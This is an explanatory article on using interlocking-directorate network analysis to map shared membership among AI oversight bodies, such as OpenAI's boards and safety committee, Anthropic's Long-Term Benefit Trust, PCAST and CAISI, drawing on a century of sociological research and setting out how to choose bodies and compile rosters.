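# Using interlocking-directorate analysis to map shared membership among AI oversight bodies

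## What an interlock is, and which bodies oversee AI developers

An interlock is a link between two organisations that share at least one member. The usual case is a director who sits on two company boards, hence the older name "interlocking directorates". For more than a century, researchers and antitrust lawyers have used lists of directors to work out which companies are closely linked, who links them, and who may be serving two interests at once. The method works for any set of bodies with membership lists, including the committees, trusts, panels and agencies that supervise companies building advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

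The sociologist G. William Domhoff gives a simple example in Who Rules America's *Interlocking Directorates*. In 2005, 13 people connected Citigroup, then the largest commercial bank in the United States, to 25 other corporations. One was Ford, which shared a director with Citigroup, so the two companies had a direct interlock. Ford also shared a director with J.P. Morgan Chase, a rival bank. US law bars competitors from sharing directors, so nobody could sit on both banks' boards, but a director from each bank sat on Ford's board. The banks therefore had an indirect interlock, in which members of two bodies meet on a third. They had another through the restaurant company Yum! Brands and eight more through nonprofit organisations.

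### From bankers' boards to networks

Domhoff traces the practice to the New England textile mills of the 1790s, whose owners held shares and board seats in several mills at once. It became a national political issue in 1912, when a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives under Arsène Pujo investigated the "money trust", the small group of New York bankers who were said to control American finance. The Pujo Committee found that the partners of J.P. Morgan & Co. and the directors of a few allied banks and trust companies held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, built on that count in *Other People's Money* (1914). He argued that sharing directors tends to suppress competition between rival companies, and that a director shared by trading partners cannot be loyal to both sides of a bargain. That same year, Congress restricted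 the sharing of directors between competitors.

Mostly from the 1970s onwards, sociologists turned tables of names like those of Pujo and Brandeis into networks and studied their overall structure. Domhoff cites the economist David Bunting and the sociologist William Roy, who showed that by the early 20th century most large American banks, insurers, railroads and manufacturers belonged to one connected network.

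Researchers usually record the raw membership lists as a two-mode network, which has two kinds of node, people and bodies, and links each person to the bodies they belong to. Connections between two people or two bodies are indirect. Citigroup connects to Ford, for example, because one director sits on both boards. Researchers can then remove the people and link every pair of bodies that share a member, which produces a simpler network called a projection.

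Most published maps of interlocks are projections, which are easier to read than the two-mode version but leave out some information. Suppose three bodies each share a member with the other two. The projection is the same triangle whether one person sits on all three bodies or three different people each sit on two. If one person makes all the links, the whole triangle disappears when that person retires from all three bodies, whereas if three people make them, any one retirement removes only one side. The two-mode version shows this difference. It can also record facts about each person's link to a body, such as the dates they joined and left and the type of seat (voting, observer, advisory, staff or held by virtue of another office).

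Seat types matter a good deal for AI because oversight bodies differ so much in their powers. An oversight body is any group with a formal role in supervising, advising on or testing an AI developer's safety conduct. Two ordinary corporate boards have much the same legal powers, so a seat on one is comparable to a seat on the other. An oversight body, however, may be able to block the release of a model, elect a company's directors or compel information, or it may only be able to advise. It helps to know which of these powers each body has before counting shared members.

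### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the Group. This structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with stockholders' returns. The Foundation holds 26 percent of the Group's equity (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but its control comes from a special class of stock.

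The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state chose not to object to the reorganisation. As long as the Foundation holds the special stock, its board alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission, to sell the company or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors.

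The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board and has the most explicit power over releases of any oversight body at either company. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but cannot sit on the Group's. The chair may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information the Group's directors regularly get, plus any other information they get on AI safety and security. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial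 interests.

Ordinarily, though, an internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a person he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker describes. The SSC can step in, but outsiders can't easily judge how readily it would. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, pointed out that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

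### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation whose outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that most trustees manage assets for particular beneficiaries, whereas these trustees must use their powers to pursue a purpose, which mirrors the company's own. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

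The trust's main power is to elect directors. It holds the only share of Class T stock, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In practice, that majority is four of the seven directors. The share has no economic rights and no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

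*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong based on the company's charter, reports that one of the four board seats the trust had the right to fill was empty in early October 2026. The vacancy made that right less valuable, because the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, says it can block important ones. Anthropic has described narrower powers. When it introduced the trust in 2023, it listed a right to be notified of some moves that might greatly change the company or what it does. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently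 capable model and of a majority of the company's shares.

Notice of this kind gives trustees time to act through the directors they elected, but it does not give them a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), from an anonymous newsletter and so a weaker source, reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for this. The trust can therefore influence a release only indirectly, by replacing directors, who can in turn direct or replace the managers.

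As a counterweight, a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders received a single Class F share at the listing. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't pick. Investors who buy the public Class A shares divide the other 49.9 percent, and Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Anthropic kept the main terms of both special shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, two days before trading began.

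Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this power a "kill switch" and contrast it with OpenAI, whose investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors. They wrote in May, before the founders had their special share and while the trust agreement was still secret. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic has since published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its S-1.

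*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. On that reading, the trust constrains the founders if they act alone, but much less if they have the employees' support.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the S-1. The committee's members are the company's own directors, whereas OpenAI's SSC sits in the parent nonprofit.

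### Advisers, public bodies and outside testers

Developers also appoint advisory councils. In 2025, OpenAI formed one on well-being and Anthropic formed one on national security and the public sector. These councils have no vote. The company chooses the members, decides what to show them and can ignore their advice, so a seat signals access to the company and perhaps its esteem, but gives the member no control.

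The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House. It dates to 1990, and President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025. Its members, who include heads of AI companies, can recommend AI policies to the president, but PCAST cannot regulate a company or block a model's release. Federal agencies, but not companies, must give it scientific and technical information when its co-chairs ask, as far as the law allows. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires PCAST to publish a charter and hold most of its meetings in public, which makes it easier to study than a private trust.

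The US government's main AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and press reports in November 2026 gave it another new name, CAISSI. A researcher who collects rosters has to treat all three names as one body, or a staff member who stayed through the changes will look like a link between separate organisations. The centre tests models and works on standards. Its access to models has rested on agreements with developers. The first two, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, let it examine major new models before and after release but gave it no power to keep a model off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar role.

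State attorneys general have a different kind of legal power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California and Delaware still regulate it as one. The California Attorney General supervises charitable assets in the state. Under the 2025 memorandum, the attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control over the Group, a change in the Group's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can request more information about any of these proposals. Senior Group staff must be available to meet every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year.

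The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a vote on model releases, and notice of a transaction doesn't include the right to forbid it. A dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general may hire outside experts to review these transactions and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. Those experts would be part of the oversight of OpenAI but wouldn't appear on any board list.

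The last group is outside evaluators, private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. They have no public authority, and their influence comes from their findings and the embarrassment a developer would face for ignoring them. They work by invitation or under contract, on terms that determine which models they can test, for how long, and what they may publish. Some now work inside the companies. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry.

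The table compares the formal powers of these bodies. Personal influence is a separate matter and can be much larger.

| Body | Block a release | Elect directors | Obtain information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Through the SSC, or by replacing Group directors | Yes, all of the Group's | Yes, through the SSC chair and any shared directors |
| SSC | Yes | No | Yes, including the chair's right to observe the Group's board |
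| LTBT | Only indirectly, through directors | Yes, four of Anthropic's seven | Advance notice of certain actions |
| Company advisory councils | No | No | What the company chooses to share |
| PCAST | No | No | From federal agencies |
| CAISI | Not under its 2024 agreements | No | By agreement with developers |
| California attorney general | No | No | Yes, on OpenAI's structure and mission |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | By contract or invitation |

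### Why one person on two of these bodies might matter

Suppose a trustee of the LTBT also advised CAISI. The overlap could be useful, because few people understand both the models and the institutions around them, and a trustee who knows what government testers find hard to check can choose directors who will take those gaps seriously. But the trustee would also be helping to choose one company's board while advising the centre that tests the models of that company and its rivals. Brandeis saw the same conflict in directors who were on both sides of a bargain, such as a loan. Rival developers might reasonably hesitate to show the centre their unreleased work.

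Overlap can also make a system of checks look more extensive than it is. A model that has passed reviews by a company board, a safety committee and an outside adviser seems to have had three separate reviews, but it may in effect have had only one if the same two or three people took part in all three.

How members are chosen is another reason to look at who they are. The LTBT's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", since neither investors nor the public can vote them out in the normal way. Because they have no electorate to study, their other memberships are among the few signs of whose views they are likely to hear.

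OpenAI's two boards show the trade-off within a single organisation. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Unlike a board of outsiders, they know the business they are meant to control, but as Aprill told Stokel-Walker, from that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair can attend the Group's board meetings but not vote. This restriction doesn't apply to the committee's other members, who may sit on both boards and vote as directors of a company whose releases their committee can halt.

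## Deciding what a shared member can be taken to show

Two membership lists can show that two bodies share a member, but not that one body influences the other. For example, someone who sits on both of OpenAI's boards might make the Foundation a better-informed overseer or a more lenient one, and the lists would be the same in either case. An analyst therefore has to decide what claim a map should support before drawing it.

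Chu and Davis (2016) point out in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that the first researchers to study company boards assumed that a well-connected elite must also be powerful. By the late 1980s, sociologists had moved on to tracing how interlocks affected companies' behaviour.

### Five reasons for sharing a member

Suppose one person sits on both a developer's safety committee and a government advisory panel. Research on companies offers at least five explanations for such a link, and each would lead an analyst to expect something different from it.

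The oldest explanation is control by banks. Brandeis thought that bankers took board seats to dominate the companies they financed. Companies needed credit, which gave the bank leverage, and the director acted as its agent on the board. On this account, the shared member in the example is a delegate of whichever body has the leverage, and should take its side at the other one. An analyst would need to know which body the member primarily belongs to, and a projection leaves that out. Chu and Davis describe how American banks remained central to the network even though the direction of their ties reversed. Early in the 20th century, bankers sat on other companies' boards, whereas by the 1960s banks were inviting the heads of large companies onto their own. Similarly, a government official on a developer's committee and a developer's executive on a government panel produce identical lines on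 a map.

Organisations may also share members to secure things they depend on, such as credit, supplies or a regulator's goodwill. The developer in the example might want early notice of policy, and the panel might want someone who has seen unreleased models. If so, links should be most common where dependence is greatest, and both organisations should want to restore the link if the member dies or resigns.

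A shared member may also be a sign of co-option, a term the sociologist Philip Selznick used in the 1940s for organisations that protect themselves by absorbing possible opponents into their leadership. A safety committee with this aim would choose a critic, or a member of a panel that could cause it trouble. The critic's public statements would then soften while the committee's decisions stayed much the same. If the decisions changed and the critic stayed critical, the critic probably influenced the committee. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a record of the critic's statements and the committee's decisions from before the appointment.

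In the class-cohesion account, business leaders who sit on many boards form a group with a common outlook, and a link between two bodies mainly shows that both recruit from that group. Useem (1979), in *The Social Organization of the American Business Elite*, studied 2,003 directors of the 797 largest US corporations in 1969. Directors with ties to several companies were substantially more likely than the rest to help run or advise nonprofits, public agencies and business associations. Useem reasoned that these directors were more visible, could draw on the resources of more companies, and made good compromise candidates when different industries wanted different representatives.

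*Social Cohesion and Political Influence of the Corporate "Inner Circle"* (2010), a handout from a University of Oregon sociology course, reports that 9 percent of directors with one board seat belonged to a federal advisory committee, compared with 18 percent of those with two seats and 25 percent of those with three or more. If cohesion explains the link in the example, the shared member should also sit on other bodies with the same people, and a successor should come from the same circle, whether or not they restore that link.

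Finally, people collect seats for their own reasons, such as pay, reputation and contacts, and selectors tend to pick people whom others have already picked. Chu and Davis estimate that in 1997 a director with two board seats was about 1.8 times as likely as a director with one to gain another within a year. The link in the example would then be a by-product of one person's success, not necessarily something either body wanted. Chu and Davis also cite research by James Westphal and colleagues in which a reputation for not watching chief executives closely could win a director more seats. A safety committee that chose members for that reputation would have a problem whether or not they also sat on government panels.

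These accounts overlap, which limits what can be concluded from any one figure. The cohesion and career accounts both predict that well-connected people will gain more seats, so neither Useem's result nor the Oregon table is evidence for one over the other. Facts about the appointment help more: who proposed the member, what the member had said about the body beforehand, which seat came first and who pays the member's salary.

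### What shared directors have changed

The best evidence that interlocks affect decisions comes from practices that spread from board to board. In the 1980s, many American companies adopted "poison pills" to defend against hostile takeovers. These typically let existing shareholders buy cheap new shares if a hostile bidder builds up a large stake, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A 1991 study by Davis tracked their spread through the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, between 1984 and 1989. The best predictor of whether a company would adopt a pill was its number of ties to boards that already had one. According to Chu and Davis's summary of the results, one such tie raised the rate of adoption by about 60 percent compared with none, and three ties more than doubled it. The effect peaked at six ties, when the rate was about 2.5 times that of companies with none.

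Poison pills suit this kind of study because the board itself decides to adopt one and the date is known, so a researcher can check which of two companies sharing a director adopted first. But companies that share directors may also share an industry, a law firm or a fear of the same bidders. Any of these could lead them to adopt pills one after another without a director passing anything on.

Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational imitation*, addressed this problem more directly by studying the acquisitions that 327 firms made between 1981 and 1990. She argued that managers who sit on another firm's board see its deals at first hand and then copy them. The data supported this, and the result held when she examined rival explanations. In her study, influence runs from the board a manager sits on to the manager's own firm. If a developer's executive joined a government panel, the closest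 parallel would be the panel's thinking influencing the developer, and any claim of influence on the panel would need separate evidence.

An interlock should also matter less to people who can learn the same things elsewhere. Haunschild and Beckman (1998) tested this in *When Do Interlocks Matter* by measuring three other sources of information. Two weakened the effect of interlocks on acquisitions, including the chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. The third strengthened it, so information from other sources can reinforce an interlock's influence as well as replace it. Firms were also more influenced by interlock partners that resembled them.

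Studies of political donations are less convincing about cause. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi, in work centred on 1980, found that companies whose executives sat together on bank boards tended to donate to similar candidates. These were indirect interlocks, like the one between Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase on Ford's board. In a 2005 study of 761 executives, also with data from 1980, the sociologist Val Burris compared the share of donations that each member of a pair gave to Republicans. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for pairs in general, but 24 points for pairs who served on the same board. Sharing a board made much more difference than working in the same industry or state.

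A single year's donations can't show whether serving on the same board made executives more alike or boards recruited people who already were. Cronin (2011), in *Networks of corporate power revisited*, a review of the field, reports that Burris found similar giving among directors as many as six steps apart in the network. One director is unlikely to have persuaded another through five intermediaries, so some of the similarity probably came from their shared social circles. Burris raises this possibility himself in *Interlocking Directorates and Political Mobilization among Corporations and Corporate Elites*, a set of discussion notes, where he suggests that interlocks may partly stand in for informal ties that are harder to measure. He also lists three ways serving together might change political behaviour: directors could exchange information, enforce the group's norms or pick up its ideology.

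According to Burris's notes, companies with the most interlocks were more moderate than average in their political giving, but directors with the most seats were more conservative than average. A researcher who used only the projection linking companies might conclude that connections moderate political behaviour, while one who linked only directors might conclude the opposite. For AI oversight, a map that links committees and panels suits claims about how those bodies behave. To find out whether well-connected overseers think alike, an analyst needs to link the people and then collect evidence of their views.

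### The precedent of trade advisers

The closest precedent for links between AI developers and a panel such as PCAST is the US system of trade advisory committees. Congress created it in the Trade Act of 1974, which requires the president to seek and consider private-sector advice on trade negotiations.

In *Corporate Unity in American Trade Policy* (2011), the sociologists Michael Dreiling and Derek Darves analysed pairs of companies, a design that lets researchers examine what two companies that act together politically have in common. Their later book, *Agents of Neoliberal Globalization* (2016), argues that closely networked corporate leaders and government officials worked together on trade policy. Dreiling and Darves report a strong correlation between corporate appointments to trade advisory posts and membership of business policy associations, so the companies whose people advised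 the government had, to a large extent, already organised with one another.

That correlation is better evidence about who gets appointed than about what the advisers achieved, since a company that cares a lot about trade has good reason both to join an association and to seek an advisory post.

An earlier study by Dreiling goes further by following one policy, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), through several stages. Domhoff (2005), in *The Corporate Community, Nonprofit Organizations, and Federal Advisory Committees*, reports that business policy groups worked through the advisory committees to develop the proposals they wanted Congress to see, and that the Business Roundtable created a lobbying alliance to win the vote, made up of companies with links to the committees. Domhoff concludes that business influence on the Commerce Department's committees reached the point of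 capture, meaning that a body serves the industry it deals with. The order of events and the resulting policy make this much better evidence than a count of shared members. However, the presidents of the time also wanted NAFTA, so agreement between executives and officials doesn't prove that the executives changed anybody's mind.

Others interpret the same overlap more favourably. Domhoff cites the political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright, who concluded in 2001 that interest groups can place their members on relevant committees, and thought this gave the government good information about what those groups really wanted. In *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023), the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate power, counted 84 percent of trade advisers as representatives of business and objected that they could see texts that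 the public could not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, answered such critics in *The Voice of Business* (2023) by pointing out that the law requires the president to seek this advice. The 84 percent figure can't settle the dispute, because it could result from either an advisory system that works as Congress intended or one that industry has captured.

Comparing different kinds of committee can help. In a 2002 study that Domhoff summarises, K. D. Karty compared federal advisory committees that met in public with those that met behind closed doors. The results supported the idea that industries had captured some committees, especially at the Departments of Commerce and Agriculture. Across all federal committees, however, 58 percent of members came from universities and research institutes and only 18 percent from companies and trade associations, so an average across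 all committees would have hidden the captured ones. Karty advised caution because the years he studied, 1997 to 2000, were unusual in some ways.

The choice of starting list also matters. Gwen Moore and colleagues took the 1998 directors of 100 corporations and 109 nonprofits and looked for their names on federal committees. Four advisory committees ranked among the 15 most central organisations in the combined network, along with Exxon Mobil and the Ford Foundation. But the study did not cover everyone on those committees, so a committee could rank as central because of a few well-connected executives, even if most of its members had no such ties.

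Memberships can also fall without any clear fall in influence. Domhoff reports a study of 200 of the largest US companies. In 1973, 72 percent of them had an executive on at least one federal advisory committee, but by 1977 only 47.5 percent did. A 1972 law had opened the committees' records to the public, and the researchers suspected that the publicity had put executives off. The executives may have lost influence when they gave up their seats, or they may have found quieter ways to exercise it. New disclosure rules for AI panels could have the same effect, so an analyst who sees overlaps decline after such a rule should look for other channels of influence before concluding that the panel has become more independent.

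### The "so what?" objection

By the 1990s, critics were asking what Mizruchi, who took up their case in a 1996 review, called the "so what?" question. Researchers kept finding clear patterns of interlocks but had trouble showing that the patterns changed anything. Cronin explains that this was a serious problem because the patterns had other possible explanations. They differed between countries in line with how companies raised capital, and boards might have appointed people they met while raising it. A small pool of qualified candidates could also create structure, and so could chance. Cronin cites a 2006 study by Martin Conyon and Mark Muldoon, which compared networks of directors in the United States, Britain and Germany with suitably constructed random networks. Chance could account for the short paths between directors that had impressed earlier researchers, but it explained the links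 between boards less well.

Mizruchi did find, in the studies he reviewed, that interlocks had helped spread takeover defences, ways of organising and financing companies, and pay practices for chief executives. Companies that shared directors also resembled each other in their political and charitable giving. Boards discuss and decide most of these matters themselves. Evidence that interlocks affected everyday operations was scarce, and evidence on profits was mixed. Most of the profit studies looked at companies at a single point in time, so they could not show whether the interlock or the performance came first.

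A member shared between AI oversight bodies is more likely to affect a committee's decisions, such as which tests to demand before a release, than the later results of those decisions, such as how safely the model behaves after a year. An analyst should therefore look for effects on decisions first, then on results.

Researchers have continued to work on Mizruchi's question. *“What do interlocks do” revisited* (Smith and Sarabi, 2020) analysed 718 publications that cite his review and found that the corporate elite and corporate governance remained prominent themes.

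### The end of the inner circle

Another weakness of many classic findings is that they describe a network that no longer exists. Chu and Davis studied 27,192 directors at 2,454 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller US companies, from 1997 to 2010. At the start of that period, the United States still had what Useem had called an "inner circle", a small group of people who each sat on many boards. In 2000, 17 directors held six or more seats on S&P 1500 boards, and the lawyer Vernon Jordan held nine. By 2010, nobody held six. Over the same decade, the average number of ties a company had to other companies fell from 7.1 to 5.0.

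So few people could matter so much because the number of links a person creates grows faster than the number of seats they hold. Someone who sits on *k* boards or oversight bodies creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links between them, so two seats create one link, five create 10, and Jordan's nine board seats created 36.

Chu and Davis attribute the change to how companies recruited directors. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals of the early 2000s, serving on many boards, once a mark of status, came to look like a sign of inattention. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was about 2.2 times as likely as a director with one to gain another. By 2009, a director with that many seats was 0.66 times as likely. To test whether recruitment could account for the thinner network, Chu and Davis simulated a history in which companies kept their old preferences. The typical distance between companies stayed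 close to its 1990s level.

Chu and Davis again used simulations to test whether older findings would still hold. For poison pills, they used Davis's original estimates to simulate the practice's spread over 20 quarters through two real networks, one of 593 large companies in 1982 and the other of the S&P 500 in 2010. In the tenth quarter, when adoption was fastest, two-thirds of the companies adopting a pill in the 1982 network had ties to at least three earlier adopters, compared with only a quarter in the 2010 network. They conclude that ties to several earlier adopters could no longer explain how a practice spreads quickly. In a similar exercise on political donations, the extra similarity between executives on the same board fell by about half between the 1997 and 2010 networks.

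Chu and Davis gave each tie the same strength in both periods of their simulations and changed only the network around it. They did not observe companies adopting poison pills in 2010 or collect executives' donations from that year. The results therefore show that practices spread less readily through a thinner network, but they do not show that a single shared director had lost influence. The inner circle's decline is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about a unified elite, but not to dismiss an overlap between two particular oversight bodies.

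Business also seems to have kept its political influence after the network thinned. According to a Newswise report, the sociologist Joshua Murray noted that US policy continued to reflect corporate interests more than those of any other group. Either companies had found other ways to act together, or shared directors had never mattered as much to their influence as researchers supposed.

### A ladder of claims

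The evidence is much better for some effects than for others, so it helps to rank the possible claims from weakest to strongest. The table applies four of them to the safety committee and the government panel.

| Claim | What it means in the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The shared member regularly meets people from both bodies | Rosters with overlapping dates, seat types and attendance records |
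| Shared information | Something the member learns at one body reaches the other | Minutes, letters or testimony, or knowledge with no other likely source |
| Similar decisions | The panel's advice and the committee's requirements grow more alike because of the link | Dated decisions from linked and unlinked bodies, a link that came first, and checks for common causes |
| Control | One body can get its way at the other against opposition | A power to appoint, remove or veto, or a documented case in which one body overrode the other |

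Rosters support the first claim, though not always fully. Chu and Davis regard company interlocks as strong ties because directors met face to face, often for a whole day every month or two. An adviser who joins two video calls a year has far less contact with other members, and one who never attends has none.

Research on poison pills and acquisitions supports the third claim for companies, but it mostly infers the second because nobody recorded what directors told each other. Such records are rare for government panels too. In 2005, Domhoff knew of only one in-depth study of how a federal advisory committee functioned. Diana Roose based it on secret minutes from a Defense Department committee that existed from 1962 to 1972. Without minutes or testimony, an analyst can say that a shared member had the opportunity to pass something on, but usually not that they did.

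Very little of the research on companies establishes control. A shared member normally has one vote among many, and a link can't show whose wishes prevailed. For AI developers, charters and contracts are better evidence of control. The OpenAI Foundation's board can remove the Group's directors even if the two boards have no members in common, and the LTBT's power over Anthropic's board comes from the stock it holds.

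It is harder to judge whether the middle two claims carry over from companies to oversight bodies. Hundreds of companies faced the same choice about poison pills, and researchers could look up when each made it. There are far fewer AI oversight bodies, they have different powers, and many of their decisions stay private. An advisory panel can't copy a safety committee's decision to halt a release the way one company can copy another's takeover defence. A more realistic test would follow one idea, such as a rule that outsiders must test a model before release, and check whether it appeared first in the recommendations and requirements of bodies that shared a member.

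Oversight bodies also have different motives from companies for sharing members. A safety committee doesn't borrow from a government panel or sell to it, so the theory that banks use shared directors to control companies applies poorly. The theory that companies share directors to secure resources fits better if the analyst replaces credit and supplies with access to models, technical knowledge and official approval.

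Some findings on corporate interlocks suggest where to look first for an effect. Cronin concludes that companies tend to use interlocks to communicate when they face uncertainty, for instance after a change in regulation. AI oversight bodies also face considerable uncertainty, which makes an effect more plausible. Haunschild and Beckman's work suggests that the effect will depend on the subject. Anyone on a government panel can read published safety research, so a colleague who also sits on a developer's committee may add little on that subject. On an unreleased model, that colleague may be the only panel member with any information, and the terms of their committee appointment will determine how much they are free to share.

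## Choosing the bodies, collecting the rosters and matching the names

Even a modest claim, such as that a shared member keeps two bodies in contact, depends on accurate rosters. The analyst has to decide which bodies to include, establish who belonged to each and when, and work out whether similar names refer to one person. A mistake in any of these steps can create a false interlock or hide a real one, and the error will carry into later calculations.

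### Where to draw the boundary

No complete list of AI oversight bodies exists, so an analyst needs a rule for what counts as one. Sociologists who study elites have the same problem. Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, describes how researchers can select people by their formal positions, their part in particular decisions or their reputation for influence.

To select by position, researchers choose the sectors they think matter, such as politics, business and the media, pick the most important organisations in each and list whoever holds the top posts. A German study from 1995 identified 3,941 people in 14 sectors this way. If researchers publish their criteria, another team could repeat the selection and get much the same list. But the method has no rule for how many sectors to include or how far down each hierarchy to go. It also treats holders of very different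 posts as equals and misses people who have influence without a post.

In his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl selected leaders by tracing who had taken part in decisions in four areas of policy. He found 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones. Their influence was highly specialised. Only 3 percent of the lesser leaders had been active in more than one area, and only three of the top 50 had successfully proposed or blocked policies in more than one. The weakness of this approach is that it misses influence that never shows up in a decision. If officials drop a proposal because they expect a powerful person to oppose it, that person does not appear in the record.

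In the 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter used reputation to identify national leaders in the United States. He asked national associations to name five top leaders each, then asked informants about the resulting list of nearly 500 people in several rounds of interviews. The informants consistently chose between 100 and 200 of them, and most of the highest-rated leaders knew each other. Dahl wrote a scathing review of the study, and Hoffmann-Lange agrees that flaws in the procedure cast serious doubt on its findings. She adds that few informants can judge influence outside their own field, so researchers who use this method tend to work from short lists and to find a small, close-knit elite.

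According to Hoffmann-Lange, scholars who expect power to be dispersed usually select people by position or by their part in decisions, while those who suspect a tight elite tend to select by reputation or from a narrow set of positions. An analyst who already believes that a handful of people run AI oversight could confirm that belief just by asking insiders who matters.

For AI, a positional rule would include every body whose oversight role is set out in a law, charter, contract or published company policy, such as the SSC, the LTBT, PCAST and CAISI, whether or not they are active. A rule based on decisions might start from the release of one model and include everyone who took part, including company staff and evaluators with early access, but not a committee that never discussed the model. An analyst could also start from the guest list of an AI summit, because taking part in any key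 event can qualify someone in the event-based approach that Marin and Wellman (2011) describe. A rule based on reputation might include a funder or a prominent researcher with no seat on any body.

Applying any of these rules requires judgement. Santilli and Scaramuzzino (2024), in *Organisational, Reputational, and Visible Leaders*, compared selecting leaders by position, reputation and public claims-making in Italian civil society, and still had difficulty deciding which kinds of leader to include and how senior they had to be.

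The choice of bodies affects even the simplest statistics. Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, warn that network measures are highly sensitive to it. For example, a network of eight bodies has 28 possible pairs, so if there are four interlocks, 14 percent of the pairs share a member. If the analyst adds four university centres that bring only one new interlock, there are five interlocks among 66 possible pairs, and the share falls to 8 percent. This makes oversight look about half as connected, although no body's membership has changed.

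A combination of rules works best here. The analyst should choose the core list by position, because readers can check each entry against a document. The analyst can then ask people in the field what is missing. Edward Laumann and David Knoke did something similar in a 1987 study of US energy and health policy, adding any organisation that at least five experts named. Bodies added this way should carry a label, so that the analyst can run every calculation with and without them.

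### Recording seats and dates

The roster should have one row for each membership, not one for each person. Each row should give the person, the body, the seat type, whether the seat has a vote, the dates of joining and leaving, the person's main employer, and the source of each fact.

| Seat type | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Takes part in the body's decisions with a vote | A member of the SSC |
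| Observer | Attends meetings or receives papers, but has no vote | The SSC's chair at meetings of OpenAI Group's board |
| Adviser | Gives advice that the body is free to ignore | A member of a developer's well-being council |
| Staff member | Works for the body | An engineer at CAISI |
| Ex officio member | Holds the seat because of another office | A White House official who co-chairs PCAST |

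Voting status needs its own column because "ex officio" describes how somebody got a seat, not whether they can vote. Advisory councils also need care because their members may vote on recommendations but still only advise the company that receives them.

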